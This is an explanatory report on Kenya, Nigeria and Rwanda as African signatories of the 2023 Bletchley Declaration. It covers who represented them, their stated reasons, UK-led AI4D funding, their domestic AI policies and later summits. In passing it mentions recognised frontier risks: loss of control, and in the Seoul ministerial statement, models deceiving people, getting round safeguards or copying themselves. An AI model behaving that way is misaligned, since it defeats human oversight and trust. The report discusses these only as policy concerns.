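# Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as African signatories of the Bletchley Declaration

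## What did Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agree to at Bletchley Park, and who represented them?

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and on cooperation between governments to manage them. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 28. The British government, under Rishi Sunak, published the text on 1 November, the first day of its two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives, academics and members of civil society groups, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

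The Declaration turned out broader than the narrow subject its hosts had planned for the meeting. The UK government's public introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), singled out two dangers from the most advanced systems. One was misuse, for instance by someone seeking help with a biological or cyber attack, and the other was loss of control over systems whose behaviour departs from human intentions. The introduction left bias, misinformation and mass automation to international processes already under way and to each country's own policy.

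### The text

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has ten paragraphs and a two-point agenda. The first three paragraphs concern AI in general. The signatories want it to be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and they hope it will benefit health, education, food security and other public services. They also accept that AI already in daily use, in areas such as housing, employment and justice, poses significant risks, and they call fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content "critically important". The text therefore includes everyday harms that the hosts had meant to leave to other forums.

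The declaration first mentions frontier AI in its fourth paragraph. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The declaration is also concerned with some narrower systems that have dangerous abilities. The definition sets no fixed threshold for computing power or measured skill. "Today" could mean November 2023, which would include a great many later models, or it could move with time, which would include only the leading systems of any given moment. Matt Clifford, an investor who served as one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told a parliamentary hearing a week afterwards that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious before the summit (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

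The signatories' best-known claim about these models is that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm means misuse, while unintentional harm covers what the text calls issues of control, where a system does not do what people meant it to do. The signatories attributed these risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern. By signing, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda accepted that catastrophic harm is possible and that understanding the risk is urgent. The declaration gives no probability or date for such harm and does not mention human extinction.

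In a later paragraph, the signatories assign a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to developers of frontier AI, including through testing and evaluation, and encourage them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. Clifford told the committee that the companies able to train models on that scale were all in the United States, London or China, with a few aspiring companies elsewhere in Europe. The passage therefore concerned firms based outside the three African countries. It gave the three governments a common statement to cite when dealing with those firms, but no power over them.

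The Declaration's agenda for future work has two points. The first is to identify AI safety risks of shared concern, build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, and keep that understanding up to date as capabilities grow. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", meaning policies that set stricter rules for more dangerous uses. These policies include more transparency from private developers, suitable evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and public-sector capability and research. The second point is the closest the Declaration comes to a domestic commitment, but it is heavily qualified. Countries collaborate "as appropriate", their approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, and they should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Neither point has a deadline, and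 no body checks progress. The signatories also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, and said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

For poorer countries the most relevant passage is a single sentence in the sixth paragraph. In it the signatories note "the importance of inclusive AI and bridging the digital divide", the gap between those who have access to digital technology and those who do not. They reaffirm that collaboration should try to involve a broad range of partners. And they "welcome" development-orientated policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth. The choice of verb matters here. On frontier risks the countries "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation, while on development they welcome policies that somebody might adopt, with no sum of money and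 no named provider. (Money did appear the same day, through a separate British-led funding programme for AI in Africa.)

The discussions at Bletchley went further into the subject than the declaration did. According to the UK government's summary, participants discussed developing countries that may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects, and the harm done by systems that learn from biased data. They also mentioned the African Union's work on a continental AI strategy. Clifford described the question to MPs as one of "AI takers and AI makers", and said the place of the global south was one of the big questions still unanswered.

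### What "signing" meant

The Declaration lists Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda at the end, under the words "The countries represented were", but has no signature lines. When an MP asked whether it was binding, Clifford answered that it was a communiqué, "not a treaty", and that it created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. A government would therefore break no legal duty under the Declaration if it never wrote an AI policy.

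British officials used several verbs for what the countries had done. In the UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), countries "agreed" the Declaration and were "endorsing" it, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke of an agreement "signed by attendees". The press mostly used "signed". Quenum (2023), in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*, also called the text a "global convention", a term that normally denotes a treaty. "Signatory" is a convenient label for the three countries, provided it means a country in whose name the statement was issued.

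The British government announced the agreement on the opening day, when its release described talks as still "underway". Negotiators must have settled the wording before most of the discussion took place, so the ministers who travelled to Bletchley were endorsing a finished text. Clifford declined to describe the negotiations, and the public record does not show who negotiated for Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda, or whether any of the three asked for changes. No document supports crediting African governments with the sentence on the digital divide.

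The official web page, updated on 13 February 2025, lists the same 28 countries as the original press release, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, along with the European Union. New Zealand, which joined on 23 October 2024, appears in a note below the list. The number of countries has therefore risen from 28 at the summit to 29.

### Who was invited

New Zealand's late addition to the Declaration is odd, because the country was on the guest list. That list, dated 31 October and also titled *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), has 27 governments besides the host. It includes New Zealand but not Chile, the reverse of the original Declaration. The list is therefore good evidence of whom the British expected on the eve of the summit, but weaker evidence of who attended.

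Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African governments on the summit's list of participants. Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa, which all have larger populations and economies than Rwanda, are missing. So is the African Union, although one of its bodies, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, is listed under academia and civil society. The companies listed include Rise Networks of Lagos, whose founder, Toyosi Akerele-Ogunsiji, later published the fullest African account of the meeting in her notes, *Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence*. She recounts speaking in two of the eight roundtables on the first day. In one she argued that countries with less data and less technical capability run a greater risk from misuse of frontier AI. In the other she argued for including all classes of citizens in the scrutiny of new technology. None of the roundtable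 chairs she names came from an African government or institution.

The British government gave general grounds for its invitations but did not explain why it chose Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda or any other particular country. In its introduction to the summit, it promised "a small number of countries" and other participants "who have already done thinking in this area", in a meeting of around 100 people. In a written answer about a Chinese company, a minister told the UK Parliament that national security had also influenced whom it invited. The invitations seem to have gone from minister to minister, since Ireland's representative told Dáil Éireann (2023), the lower house of the Irish parliament, that Donelan had invited him.

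Geography and income probably counted for more in the selection of the African countries than their earlier thinking on AI. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023, but neither Kenya nor Nigeria yet had a national strategy. Michael Frank, then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the British had sought a broad group of countries "from each region and income group". He also observed that nine of the countries present were not members of the G7 group of large industrial democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the Global Partnership on AI. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the nine.

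That observation helps clarify the hosts' plan to leave bias and automation to other processes. They named the OECD, the Global Partnership, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. The three African governments had no seat in any of these, though they did at the United Nations and its agency UNESCO. The invitation to Bletchley had some value, even though the declaration was not binding, because it brought them into a discussion of AI with the countries where the leading developers are based. Only three of Africa's 54 states were present, so the gathering was not representative of the continent. A commentary on a London School of Economics blog made the broader criticism that the organisers called the forum global but invited only a few countries.

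On 2 November Sunak chaired a smaller session on testing new models before their release. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten governments and the European Union as participants, none of them African. Clifford explained that the session was for countries with "aligned values" and long-standing security cooperation. Ministers from all 28 countries were invited to a parallel track under Donelan, whose main result was agreement to support a scientific report on frontier AI. The governments in Sunak's session planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be deployed, and to "look to support" testing capability in developing countries. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda therefore had no part in the testing agreement, though they might receive other governments' findings.

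### The representatives

There is good evidence that Bosun Tijani, the Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, represented Nigeria. Nairametrics, a Nigerian business publication, reported this during the summit in *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on AI safety*. *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*, from the African technology news site Condia, includes a photograph of him there and quotes from his speech. Akerele-Ogunsiji, who was present, also summarises his remarks.

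Rwanda's representative was almost certainly Paula Ingabire, the Minister of ICT and Innovation. The caption to Condia's photograph places her at the summit, in the same row as Tijani, and Akerele-Ogunsiji's notes include a picture of her. Neither source reports anything she said in the sessions.

Kenya's representative is harder to identify. Condia names no Kenyan delegate, and Akerele-Ogunsiji's summary of the ministers' remarks does not mention Eliud Owalo, the responsible minister as Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. The case for his attendance rests on a UK government press release about the African funding programme, *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), which quotes him (as "Owallo") alongside Tijani and Ingabire. But the release also quotes executives of Google, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation and does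 not state where any of these people were, so the quotation shows only that Owalo or his office supplied a statement.

Another Kenyan, Philip Thigo, does appear in two of the pictures in her notes, with captions that describe him as a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The United Nations was on the guest list in its own right, so he may have attended on its behalf. But Citizen Digital's *Kenyan technology expert Philip Thigo appointed to UN advisory body on AI* also describes him as an adviser to the Kenyan government on open government, and reports that Owalo had recently appointed him to help reform the communications sector. He could have represented Kenya or accompanied its representative, but neither source gives him either role.

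King Charles was on a state visit to Kenya from 31 October to 3 November, according to The Royal Family's *The King and Queen will undertake a State Visit to Kenya*, and he addressed the opening of the summit by video. The visit might have kept a Kenyan minister at home, but the overlap with the summit doesn't establish whether Owalo stayed in Kenya.

The Declaration lists Kenya among the countries represented, but who represented it remains unconfirmed. In November 2023, in the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the junior minister Saqib Bhatti answered a request for the attendance list by pointing to the published list of organisations. Two months later, in the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), he clarified that this list showed those who had confirmed beforehand, and said that a more detailed one would follow after data-protection checks. No such list seems to have appeared,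 and Kenyan government and news sources do not identify the delegate.

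## Why did the three governments sign, and has policy at home matched their reasons?

None of the three governments seems to have published its reasons for joining the Declaration. The evidence is a speech Bosun Tijani gave at the summit and one short comment from each minister in the British press release on AI funding for Africa. The ministers' comments are about the funding. The UK government quoted British, French and South Korean officials in its main release on the Declaration, but no African minister.

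On 2 November 2023 the British Deputy High Commission in Nigeria gave the local press its own version of the Declaration release, which Arise News published as *28 Countries Agree To Safe and Responsible Development of Frontier AI*. This version included Tijani's comment from the funding release, word for word, so Nigerian readers saw it presented as his view of the Declaration. But the comment refers to "accelerating our investment in the use of AI for good", which makes sense only for the funding programme.

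### The ministers' reasons

In that comment Tijani described AI as a faster way to acquire knowledge and apply it to Nigeria's social and economic problems. He said policymakers had a duty to ensure the country could share in creating value from AI, and that it should work with "long-standing allies" to build its capacity. His summit speech covered similar ground. According to Condia, he praised the prospect of wide access to "insights and intelligence for global development", then added that people must stay conscious of the need for "safe ethical and inclusive development". Akerele-Ogunsiji reports that he also called for better infrastructure and policy frameworks in African countries and thanked the British government for including Nigeria in its funding programme.

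Eliud Owalo was the only one of the three to mention risk in the funding release. He said that a broad coalition of partners would open opportunities and widen preparedness for risks, but he didn't specify the risks. He also said the partnership would ensure that developing countries "are not left behind in the AI revolution".

Paula Ingabire wanted Africans to be "producers, not just consumers" of AI, with Rwanda as a place where they could develop and try out products for the continent. She argued that Africa had fallen behind in earlier technological revolutions because it lacked the capacity to make things locally and add value to them. She returned to this theme at an East African science conference in 2026, saying that the "greatest risk is remaining consumers of AI systems built elsewhere", since systems trained on foreign data may misdiagnose patients or misclassify crops (Nkurunziza,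 in *Africa Must Build Its Own AI, Says Rwanda's ICT Minister*). Condia's *Africa can't afford to be left behind in AI* (2025) reports that Tijani gave a similar warning about consumption at a Nigerian technology fair.

In these statements from November 2023, no minister discusses catastrophic harm, loss of control or the misuse of frontier models. Tijani's word "safe" could cover all three, but nothing else in his reported remarks suggests he meant them. The ministers' reasons fit the Declaration's opening paragraphs on public benefit much better than its central claim about frontier AI. A plausible explanation for the signatures is that joining required little of the three governments and gave them a place in the discussion, but no minister is on record as saying so.

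### The AI for Development programme

The programme the ministers welcomed is called AI for Development, or AI4D. In November 2023 the UK government put the collaboration at £80 million ($100 million), of which Britain would pay £38 million. It named Canada, the United States and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as fellow funders, along with partners in Africa, but gave no breakdown of the other £42 million.

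Britain's aims included creating or expanding at least eight AI research labs at African universities and helping at least ten countries write sound rules for AI. Britain also hoped to bring the benefits of AI to 700 million speakers of 46 African languages. Nigeria was to get postgraduate research training and locally focused datasets, while Kenya was to get support for developing and expanding innovations. The announcement contained nothing specific for Rwanda.

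No source shows that the funding was a reward for signing, although Tijani's thanks and the announcement of the money on the same day as the Declaration might suggest it. The pattern of spending counts against the idea. By April 2025 the programme was supporting labs in Senegal, Ghana, Tanzania, Uganda and South Africa, none of which had signed, while Nigeria was still waiting for its lab. The programme also grew out of an earlier one, which Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder of research, had started with Sweden's aid agency in 2020, according to AI4D.

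Those details come from *AI for Development* (2025), the first annual review by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). The FCDO's budget for the programme had risen to £53 million, or £63.6 million with IDRC's contribution, for the five years to March 2029. Some of the increase was for Asia, since Britain and Canada had announced an extra £20 million in 2024 to extend the work to the Indo-Pacific. The FCDO had paid out about £6.5 million in the first year.

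The reviewers counted 12 labs in 11 African countries, ten of them with British support. But they described two of those ten, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, as "soon to be established". The other eight match the target of eight, although the count includes existing labs that the programme expanded. Kenya and Rwanda had one lab each, and Kenya also hosted a policy hub for East Africa and a network on AI and food. At that stage the programme had supported only 19 graduate and postgraduate students, and its innovations had reached only 1,100 people. Projects in the three countries included a tool for growers of a Nigerian yellow pepper and another that translates spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language.

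Progress towards helping ten countries with regulation is harder to judge. According to FCDO, researchers funded by the programme helped to draft the national AI strategies of Kenya, Nigeria and four other African countries, and the programme's evidence informed 11 new policies or regulations. These figures combine strategies, policies and regulations, and contributing to a strategy is a less concrete achievement than helping a government put rules into force. FCDO was also assessing its own programme, and gave it an A+.

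IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* lists the US Agency for International Development (USAID) among the collaboration's original funders, and an AI4D leaflet listed it as a core funder. The US government closed the agency in 2025. In April of that year, FCDO already referred to "previous involvement from USAID" and said the agency had agreed to co-fund a computing project before its "restructure". A later IDRC list includes Canadian, British and German public bodies and the Gates Foundation, but no American agency. How much of its share the United States paid is not public, nor is whether another funder made up the difference.

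Britain has continued to announce projects. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026), published in February, puts the British contribution at £58 million, presumably committed but not yet all spent. It announces a hub for 40 African languages, six fewer than in the 2023 aims, and a computing hub at the University of Cape Town.

The longer-term outlook is less certain because Britain is cutting its aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027/28, according to Bond's *New FCDO Annual Report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026). Wayan Vota, who writes about technology in development, found that the government's July 2026 statement of aid priorities did not include digital work. AI4D is still due to run until March 2029, but Vota could not establish which budget line pays for it (*FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where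 Is the Money?*, 2026).

AI4D eventually took up safety as a subject in its own right. In late 2025 its funders added an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in South Africa, which was not at Bletchley. The hub, based in Cape Town, aims to get African priorities represented in global debates on safety (IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025)).

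### Whether the safety agenda served African interests

Critics of the summit objected to both its subject and its guest list. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, and Trisha Ray, of the Atlantic Council think tank, thought it remarkable that low- and middle-income governments such as those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part. But they found the Global South poorly represented outside government, among many American and European institutions. Short notice was part of the reason. Hall and Ray (2023) pointed out in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that non-government participants received their invitations a month or less before the summit, while British visas took three weeks on average.

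Hall and Ray also argued that talk of catastrophe was hindering work on more immediate problems such as misinformation and threats to elections. They suspected that 27 countries could agree more easily on vague long-term risks than on issues that already divided them. Trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity" for similar reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review* (2023). The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, wanted the Global South to be better represented at later meetings, because some research suggested that generative AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

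*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, presents Bletchley's narrow agenda as a complement to the wider work of other international bodies. That justification is weaker for Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which had no seat in most of those bodies and so had fewer places to raise subjects that Bletchley left out.

Frontier risk and African concerns also overlap more than the critics implied. At a webinar in February 2025, Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, said that accounts of AI safety often favour Western perspectives and technical risks over wider social harms. But another speaker, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety, defined the field as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow with the technology. She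 said that in Africa this means dealing with poverty, conflict, weak state institutions and other conditions that make such harm harder to manage.

Chege also argued in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) that African developers and safety researchers rely heavily on models shared by foreign companies. Those companies decide on their own what to release and sometimes to whom, and their governments may push them to release less, citing national security. On this view, foreign decisions about frontier models directly affect African users.

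Sumaya Nur Adan, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and two co-authors make the strongest positive case in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025). They argue that poorer countries can pursue both safety and growth. States with fewer resources suffer more from technological failures, they argue, so prevention is worth more to them. Their main example is a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which they say cost the country around 2.4% of its annual GDP. More capable AI could make such attacks more frequent. They add that people adopt technology they trust. They cite the Kenyan mobile payment service M-PESA, whose security and institutional backing reassured its first users. Clear rules can also attract investors, and countries that take part in international talks are better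 placed to defend their own interests.

The argument is persuasive on cybersecurity, which the Declaration names as an area of special concern, but the evidence is uneven. The article puts the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at $4.12 billion and also at 10% of their GDP. Both figures can't be right, because the continent's GDP is in the trillions of dollars. M-PESA shows that a secure service can win customers, but not that a government gains much by spending scarce money on the risks of frontier models it neither builds nor controls. The three countries therefore have a stronger case for protecting their own systems and having a say in rules made by others than for testing advanced models themselves.

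### Policy at home

One test of domestic policy, based on the ministers' own reasons, is whether it widens access to AI and helps local people build it. Another comes from the Declaration, whose signatories agreed to build risk-based policies and the public capability to test for safety. Rwanda was already ahead on the first test because of its April 2023 policy, which came seven months before the summit and so cannot be credited to Bletchley. The policy covered AI literacy, infrastructure, data, adoption in the public and private sectors, and ethical implementation. According to Condia, the government had earmarked about $76.5 million for it over five years, which is roughly three-quarters of the announced value of the whole AI4D collaboration.

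**Nigeria** had no national AI strategy when it signed, but Tijani had said in August 2023 that he would produce one, continuing work his predecessor had begun. In October he launched a scheme of ₦5 million grants for 45 startups and researchers. The strategy was being drafted in the year to March 2025, when AI4D's researchers contributed to it.

The Nigerian government's newer project is a National AI Trust, a body separate from government that would guide the country's AI adoption, investment and "responsible innovation". The Trust was still being designed in 2026, when Tijani held a two-day meeting on it in London, the only one of three meetings on the subject to take place abroad. Warwick Business School hosted the London meeting and listed participants from Microsoft, Goldman Sachs and UNESCO. One of the school's academics spoke on how the Trust could stay independent.

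Tijani presented the Trust mainly as a way to compete. He said AI was becoming "the operating system for how countries compete" and that competitiveness began with good governance. He also wanted the Trust to help Africa gain representation in a field dominated by the United States and the West. These aims closely match what he said in 2023. The published accounts of the meeting do not mention testing advanced models or preparing for their misuse, though the Trust is still being designed and could take on either.

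The largest sums are for infrastructure. Tijani's ministry plans to lay 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. A Warwick representative said Tijani had secured over $2 billion for it, but Canice reported for the state broadcaster, in *Minister Unveils Nigeria's AI Trust Vision*, that he was still trying to raise the money.

**Kenya** has produced the most written regulation of the three. In 2023 it governed AI through existing law, chiefly the Data Protection Act of 2019. In March 2025 the government launched a national AI strategy for 2025–2030, which prioritises health, education and agriculture and aims to make Kenya the regional leader in AI research and commercialisation (University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025)). According to the OECD's summary, the strategy also calls for "AI risk and safety mechanisms", impact assessments and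 sector-specific standards.

Kenya planned to follow with a broader policy by June 2026 (Chepkorir, *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*, 2026). The ministry opened a draft for comment on 21 July and gave the public two weeks to reply (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*, 2026). No adopted version seems to have appeared since.

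*Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging* (2026), from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy, lists the draft's aims as innovation, infrastructure, skills, sustainable development and Kenya's "economic resilience and strategic autonomy". The draft also covers technologies such as robotics and quantum computing if they meet two of four tests, one of which is unresolved ethical or safety risk (Khusoko, 2026). Lawyers at Bowmans noted that the draft sets out a programme of changes to existing laws, so much of the regulation would come through those changes (Issaias and Khaoma, *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, 2026).

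A separate Artificial Intelligence Bill would go further by creating an independent AI Commissioner and setting governance, transparency and accountability requirements for high-risk systems, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). This is the closest any of the three has come to the "risk-based" policy in the Declaration. EY expected the heaviest effects in critical or high-impact settings, which suggests that the bill sorts systems mainly by where people use them. The Declaration's concern with frontier AI, however, is about what a model can do, whoever uses it.

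Some Kenyan officials now speak about rising AI capability. Emmanuel Kata, of the ministry's ICT Security Directorate, told a university audience at a presentation of the International AI Safety Report that threats were growing as fast as AI itself (The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (2026)). His remark is closer to the Declaration's subject than anything Owalo is known to have said in 2023.

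**Rwanda** has deliberately chosen a different order. Ingabire said on a panel in February 2026 that her government first looks for the most beneficial uses of AI, then writes rules to fit them. She preferred this to a "very abstract regulatory framework" that might miss the real risks. The uses she described include lesson planning for teachers and decision support for community health workers. A data protection law applies to all these uses, and the government expects foreign partners to train Rwandans and develop systems with them.

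This approach suits the dangers she talks about most. If a diagnostic tool was trained on data from foreign patients, a health regulator can require tests on Rwandan patients before clinics use it. The approach is much weaker against misuse of a general-purpose model, because someone planning a cyber attack will not apply for approval, and dozens of approved applications may run on the same model.

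Ingabire seems to leave that kind of problem to international agreement. When the moderator recalled Bletchley and asked whether a global compact on AI was possible, she said it was, provided it reflected different cultures and circumstances. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), she describes shared standards that would be "non-negotiables" for everyone who builds or deploys AI, which each country would adapt to its own needs. She did not say what the standards should contain or who would enforce them.

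## What part did they take in the Seoul, Paris and later summits?

After Bletchley, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined nearly all the broad statements from the AI summits, but few of the texts that smaller groups of governments issued on testing and controlling frontier AI. The main exception was in September 2026, when Kenya's president signed a call for human control of the most advanced models.

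### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, and each session produced its own text.

No African state took part in the leaders' session at Seoul. *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations, the OECD and representatives of AI developers. Australia did not attend but became the tenth country to join the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. Governments later used the Statement of Intent as the basis for a network of AI safety institutes. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces both documents.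 The leaders promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. But the Statement of Intent cites Sunak's smaller session on testing at Bletchley, which had no African participants either.

The ministers' text from the AI Seoul Summit, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), had a much wider membership of 27 countries and the EU, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. It also covers dangerous models in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks by giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission.

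The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without measures to reduce them. They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this as a commitment by 27 nations to set red lines. The ministers' wording is weaker, and the statement issued in Paris nine months later contains no thresholds.

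In one passage, ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their jurisdictions. This applies quite directly to Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, because a country's citizens and companies can use foreign models even if it has no domestic developer. The passage on outside evaluation is less relevant to them because it concerns models developed within a signatory's territory.

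On development, the ministers said they were "committed to promoting AI education", including by building skills and digital literacy, and recognised a need for joint research with developing countries. This is firmer than the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories only welcomed such policies, but the ministers promised no money. They also recognised that testing methods need to account for cultural and linguistic diversity.

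Rwanda seems to have been the only one of the three with a prominent delegation in Seoul. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 "main participants" in the ministers' session, and Rwanda is the only African government among them. *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, a report in South Korea's Asia Business Daily, also names Rwanda but not Kenya or Nigeria.

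Their absence from these lists was not unusual. Nine of the 27 countries that adopted the statement, including Italy and the Netherlands, are missing from the Japanese list, and China attended without adopting it. Kenya and Nigeria may have agreed to the text remotely, as Australia did with the leaders' documents, or sent officials too junior to be listed as main participants.

Neither source names Rwanda's delegate. Paula Ingabire is the likely candidate because she was the responsible minister before and after the summit, but no available account records her attendance in Seoul or what Rwanda said there.

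### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed its main text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Britain, which had started the series, did not sign, and neither did the United States. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa also signed, so the three were no longer the only African governments in the process.

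The focus had also moved away from safety. In Seoul, ministers had put safety first and given it six numbered paragraphs. The Paris Statement has six paragraphs in total, and only one is mainly about trust and safety. In it the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They do not mention weapons or models that evade human control. Their first priority is making AI more accessible to reduce digital divides, followed by innovation, employment and the environment.

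This agenda was much closer to what the three ministers had asked for in 2023, when they talked about building African capacity and not being left behind. It also came with a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared data, open models, computing, training and other resources that serve the public. A footnote to the Paris Statement lists nine founding members: Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India and Slovenia. Arise News' *AI Paris Summit* put the number at eight. Rwanda was not a founding member, but the signatories named its forthcoming summit in Kigali first among the next "AI milestones".

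Kenya's part in Paris is the best documented, because two of its officials wrote about it in Nation.Africa's *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* (2025). They were William Kabogo, by then cabinet secretary for ICT, the post Eliud Owalo held at the time of Bletchley, and Philip Thigo, now Kenya's special envoy on technology. They write that "we" met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that the company committed to working with Kenyan technology hubs and startups. The wording suggests that at least one of them was there, although the article does not list the delegation.

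Kabogo and Thigo give three principles for Kenya's participation: AI should meet local needs, include all Kenyans and limit its environmental impact. They report that Kenya endorsed a separate Paris Charter on Public Interest AI and pledged to support Current AI, a partnership with an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI appears to be the public-interest platform under another name, since it has the same purpose and all the supporters they mention are among the platform's founders. They do not say whether Kenya would contribute money.

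Kabogo and Thigo's article, an official account, overstates support for the Paris Statement. They write that more than 100 countries endorsed it, but that is the number of countries participants came from, and far fewer signed.

Nigeria's and Rwanda's roles are less well documented. Arise News based its report on a French press release and named no Nigerian delegate, and the signatory lists include countries but not their representatives. It remains unclear who represented the two governments in Paris or what they said.

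### Kigali, April 2025

Rwanda was planning its own meeting well before Paris. Benamara (2024) reported in *Rwanda to Host Africa’s First High-Level AI Summit in Kigali* that Ingabire announced it in August 2024, when the government hoped to hold it by the end of that year. The Global AI Summit on Africa eventually took place on 3 and 4 April 2025. It was a regional event, separate from the series that began at Bletchley. Ingabire's ministry and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a technology policy centre, hosted it in collaboration with the World Economic Forum.

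More than 1,000 people attended the summit. President Paul Kagame told them that Africa must be "an active player" in AI and not just a market for it, according to UNDP's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*. Ingabire had made the same argument in 2023.

The summit ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. According to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, the work was facilitated by Rwanda's centre, the intergovernmental body Smart Africa and a company called Qhala, with support from the Gates Foundation. The full text is available in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its preamble cites the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, but most of the commitments concern building an African AI industry:

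- training more AI specialists and teaching the public about the technology's benefits and risks
- creating open African datasets and models
- building computing infrastructure under African control
- favouring African suppliers when buying AI
- setting up a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and philanthropic money

The signatories also endorsed an Africa AI Council and an African scientific panel on AI, which would study risks as well as opportunities. They called for safeguards to prevent harm and protect privacy, but the declaration does not address frontier models or severe risks.

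Its language is firmer than that of the Bletchley Declaration. It uses "we shall" throughout and closes like a treaty, with ministers and officials "duly authorized" to sign. But it sets no deadlines, does not specify who will pay into the fund and has no procedure for governments that fail to act.

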